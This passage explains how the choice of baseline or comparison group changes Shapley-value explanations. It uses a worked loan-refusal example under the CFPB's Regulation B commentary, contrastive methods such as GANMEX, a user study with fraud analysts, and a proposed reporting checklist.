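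Merrick and Taly draw on norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986. In this theory, an event brings alternatives to mind, and the event seems to need explaining if those alternatives seem more normal. Someone who asks why it happened is then asking about the difference between the event and the normal alternative.

In an earlier experiment, Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about a man who died in a car crash on his way home. In one version, he had taken an unusual route, and in the other, he had left work unusually early. When people completed the phrase "if only", they mentioned the route more often if it was unusual, and the time more often if that was unusual. Changing either would have saved him, but people were more inclined to fault the one with the more likely alternative.

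Averaging over a population has a similar effect on attribution scores. In another of Merrick and Taly's examples, a moving company's model recommends applicants only if they are male and good at lifting. Men make up 90% of the applicants. Half of all applicants are good lifters, and all of the good lifters are men. For a man who is a good lifter, Kernel SHAP's marginal removal gives 0.45 to lifting and 0.05 to being male.

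Merrick and Taly see this difference as a product of the data, since the model treats the two features alike. Norm theory suggests that many people would find it natural, because nearly all the applicants are men and lifting sets this one apart. But it would mislead someone checking for discrimination. The model rejects every woman, and sex gets little credit only because few women applied. Sex and lifting get 0.5 each if we compare the man with the women in the data, but sex gets the full 1 if we compare him with a hypothetical woman who lifts equally well.

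### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States have to disclose their main reasons for refusing credit, and the official guidance on finding those reasons relies on comparison groups. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, describes two methods for lenders that use a scoring system. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for only those whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". Lenders may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

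If a scorecard simply adds up points for each factor, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the reference group's average for it. The two methods therefore amount to Shapley values with different reference groups.

The loan model works like such a scorecard as long as everyone has a permanent job, with each 10,000 of income adding 3 points and each 10,000 of debt subtracting 3. The pass mark is 19, as before. Suppose five such people applied last month:

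| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 19 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 19 |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 16 |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 31 |
| 90,000 | 40,000 | 25 |

Our applicant, who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000, scored 16 and was 3 points short. The reason for the refusal depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Average score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 22 | −6 | 0 |
| The two who just passed | 19 | +1.5 | −4.5 |
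| The one who passed on the same income | 19 | 0 | −3 |

Comparing our applicant with all applicants gives income as the reason for the refusal, while comparing them with those who just passed gives debt. The lender needn't say in the refusal letter which comparison it used. According to the CFPB, the letter can say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so our applicant might read only "income" or "debt".

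The last row may be the most helpful to an applicant who wants to pass next time. It compares the applicant with a person who has the same job and income, which are hard to change quickly, and shows that paying off 10,000 of debt would have been enough. Another applicant might be tied to a mortgage but able to work longer hours, and would need a comparison with someone who has the same debt. The lender needs to know what the applicant can change to choose the right comparison.

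But if the lender also scored length of residence, a comparison with someone who had lived at their address equally long would leave that factor out, even if it had lowered the applicant's score more than debt did. The CFPB doesn't allow lenders to omit a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. This kind of comparison is therefore useful as advice, but risky as the only basis for the official reasons. It also wouldn't help an applicant who suspects that the model penalises something they can't change.

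The commentary officially interprets the regulation, and lenders who follow it in good faith are protected from civil liability. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended effective July 21, 2026, still contains both methods. An April 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B, including its treatment of disparate impact, but the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page lists no change to how lenders select reasons. According to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about refusal notices, including one on decisions based on complex algorithms.

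Neither method fits a model with interactions very well. If the points for income depended on whether an applicant had a permanent job, income would have no separate score to compare with an average. Shapley values are one way to divide the points, but the commentary doesn't mention them. A lender using them would have to judge whether the results were similar enough to those of the two methods the commentary describes.

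### Comparing with another outcome

Researchers have also tried to build the alternative outcome into the method. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019), an early attempt, uses ordinary Shapley values to find which factors work for or against a classification. Later methods change the baseline. One searches for a small change to the input that would produce the desired outcome, then uses the changed input as the baseline. Another keeps only the reference inputs whose outputs fall in a chosen range, as in the comparison with accepted applicants.

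The search needs a definition of "small". Our applicant would reach 19 with either 10,000 more income or 10,000 less debt, so the two changes tie if we measure them in money. Measured as a share of each feature's range among last month's five applicants, the income change is one sixth and the debt change is one quarter. The search would then choose the income change, giving income −3 and debt 0. This choice happens inside the software, so the applicant is unlikely to notice it.

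When a model chooses among several classes, a person may want to know why it chose one class and not a particular rival. Suppose an image classifier's husky score gets 5 points from fur and 2 from a collar. If the baseline is a blank picture, fur is the main reason for the label "husky". To explain why the model chose "husky" and not "wolf", the baseline can instead be a wolf without a collar. Fur then gets 0, because the wolf has fur too, and the collar gets 2.

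GANMEX, which Shih, Tien and Karnin proposed in 2020, trains a generator to turn an image into a similar, realistic example of the rival class, which then serves as the baseline. The training uses the classifier being explained. The attributions depend on what the generator changes. If it changes the background as well as the object, for example from a garden to a forest, the background can get credit, and the user has to decide whether that belongs in the explanation.

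### An experiment with fraud analysts

A contrastive explanation may fit the question and still not help anyone. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values on 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews, using data on maternal health, two kinds of credit, personal income and real card payments. For each case, they saw a model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest attribution scores, along with short written reasons. They judged whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity.

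The table shows two common benchmarks and their effects on people. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.5 means the odds were 50% higher. Accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| How absent features are handled | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
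|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal removal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional removal | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual search | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
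| Cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead analysts to rely too much on the model. The benchmarks also predicted people's reactions poorly. The version using zeros did best on deletion and the one using the chosen range of outputs did best on insertion, yet these two got the lowest ratings for clarity. Across individual cases, no benchmark measure was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

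To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the scores. For the counterfactual version, the network's top feature matched that of a slower, more careful calculation only 53% of the time, compared with 90% when the baseline was zeros. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well accurate counterfactual explanations would work. It is still worrying that people became more confident with explanations that often put the wrong feature first.

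The study also doesn't test Merrick and Taly's full proposal. Participants didn't choose a comparison, and the researchers kept the display the same and didn't reveal which version was in use. A chart based on cases with a chosen range of outputs may be confusing if nobody explains what those cases are. Participants also reviewed other people's cases, and someone who has been refused a loan might find different explanations helpful.

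### Who chooses the comparison?

A lender that is free to choose the comparison can also choose which reason comes first, even if it uses only people who scored exactly 19. Compared with someone who earns 30,000 and has no debt, our applicant gets +3 for income and −6 for debt. Compared with someone who earns 60,000 and owes 30,000, the applicant gets −6 for income and +3 for debt. Neither result requires the lender to alter the model or make a false calculation.

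Using the average of a whole group leaves less room for this than choosing one person. Defining the group before seeing the case and using the same definition for everyone would also help. Some freedom would remain because the CFPB doesn't specify how far above the pass mark still counts as "slightly above".

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist in their July 2026 survey. They present it as a proposal to authors and reviewers, and not as a standard that the field has agreed on. Five of its items would help a reader notice a convenient choice:

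- The baseline or reference distribution, including the number of samples, would reveal whether the lender compared the applicant with everyone, with people who just passed, or with one selected person.
- The value function would show whether the scores come from marginal or conditional removal.
- The model and output would show whether the scores explain a probability, a raw score or something else.
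- The definition and display of features would reveal whether a chart shows only the size of each score, which would hide the fact that income counted in the applicant's favour.
- The sample size, random seed and uncertainty would let someone repeat the calculation. With an interval as wide as −36 to 15, a person could keep drawing new samples until a feature had the desired sign.

The item on axioms wouldn't help in choosing a baseline, because Shapley values satisfy the same axioms whichever of the two people who scored 19 is the baseline. A good result on a deletion test wouldn't settle the choice either, because the test uses its own baseline.

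In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, a report on a credit-risk model with 14 features gives the reference distribution as 1,000 samples from the training data. A reader can therefore tell that the scores don't compare a refused applicant specifically with people who just passed. But the checklist doesn't require the report's author to explain why they chose that distribution or say whether they tried others first. An auditor with access to the model could recompute the scores with other distributions, but the applicant couldn't, because they have only the refusal letter.
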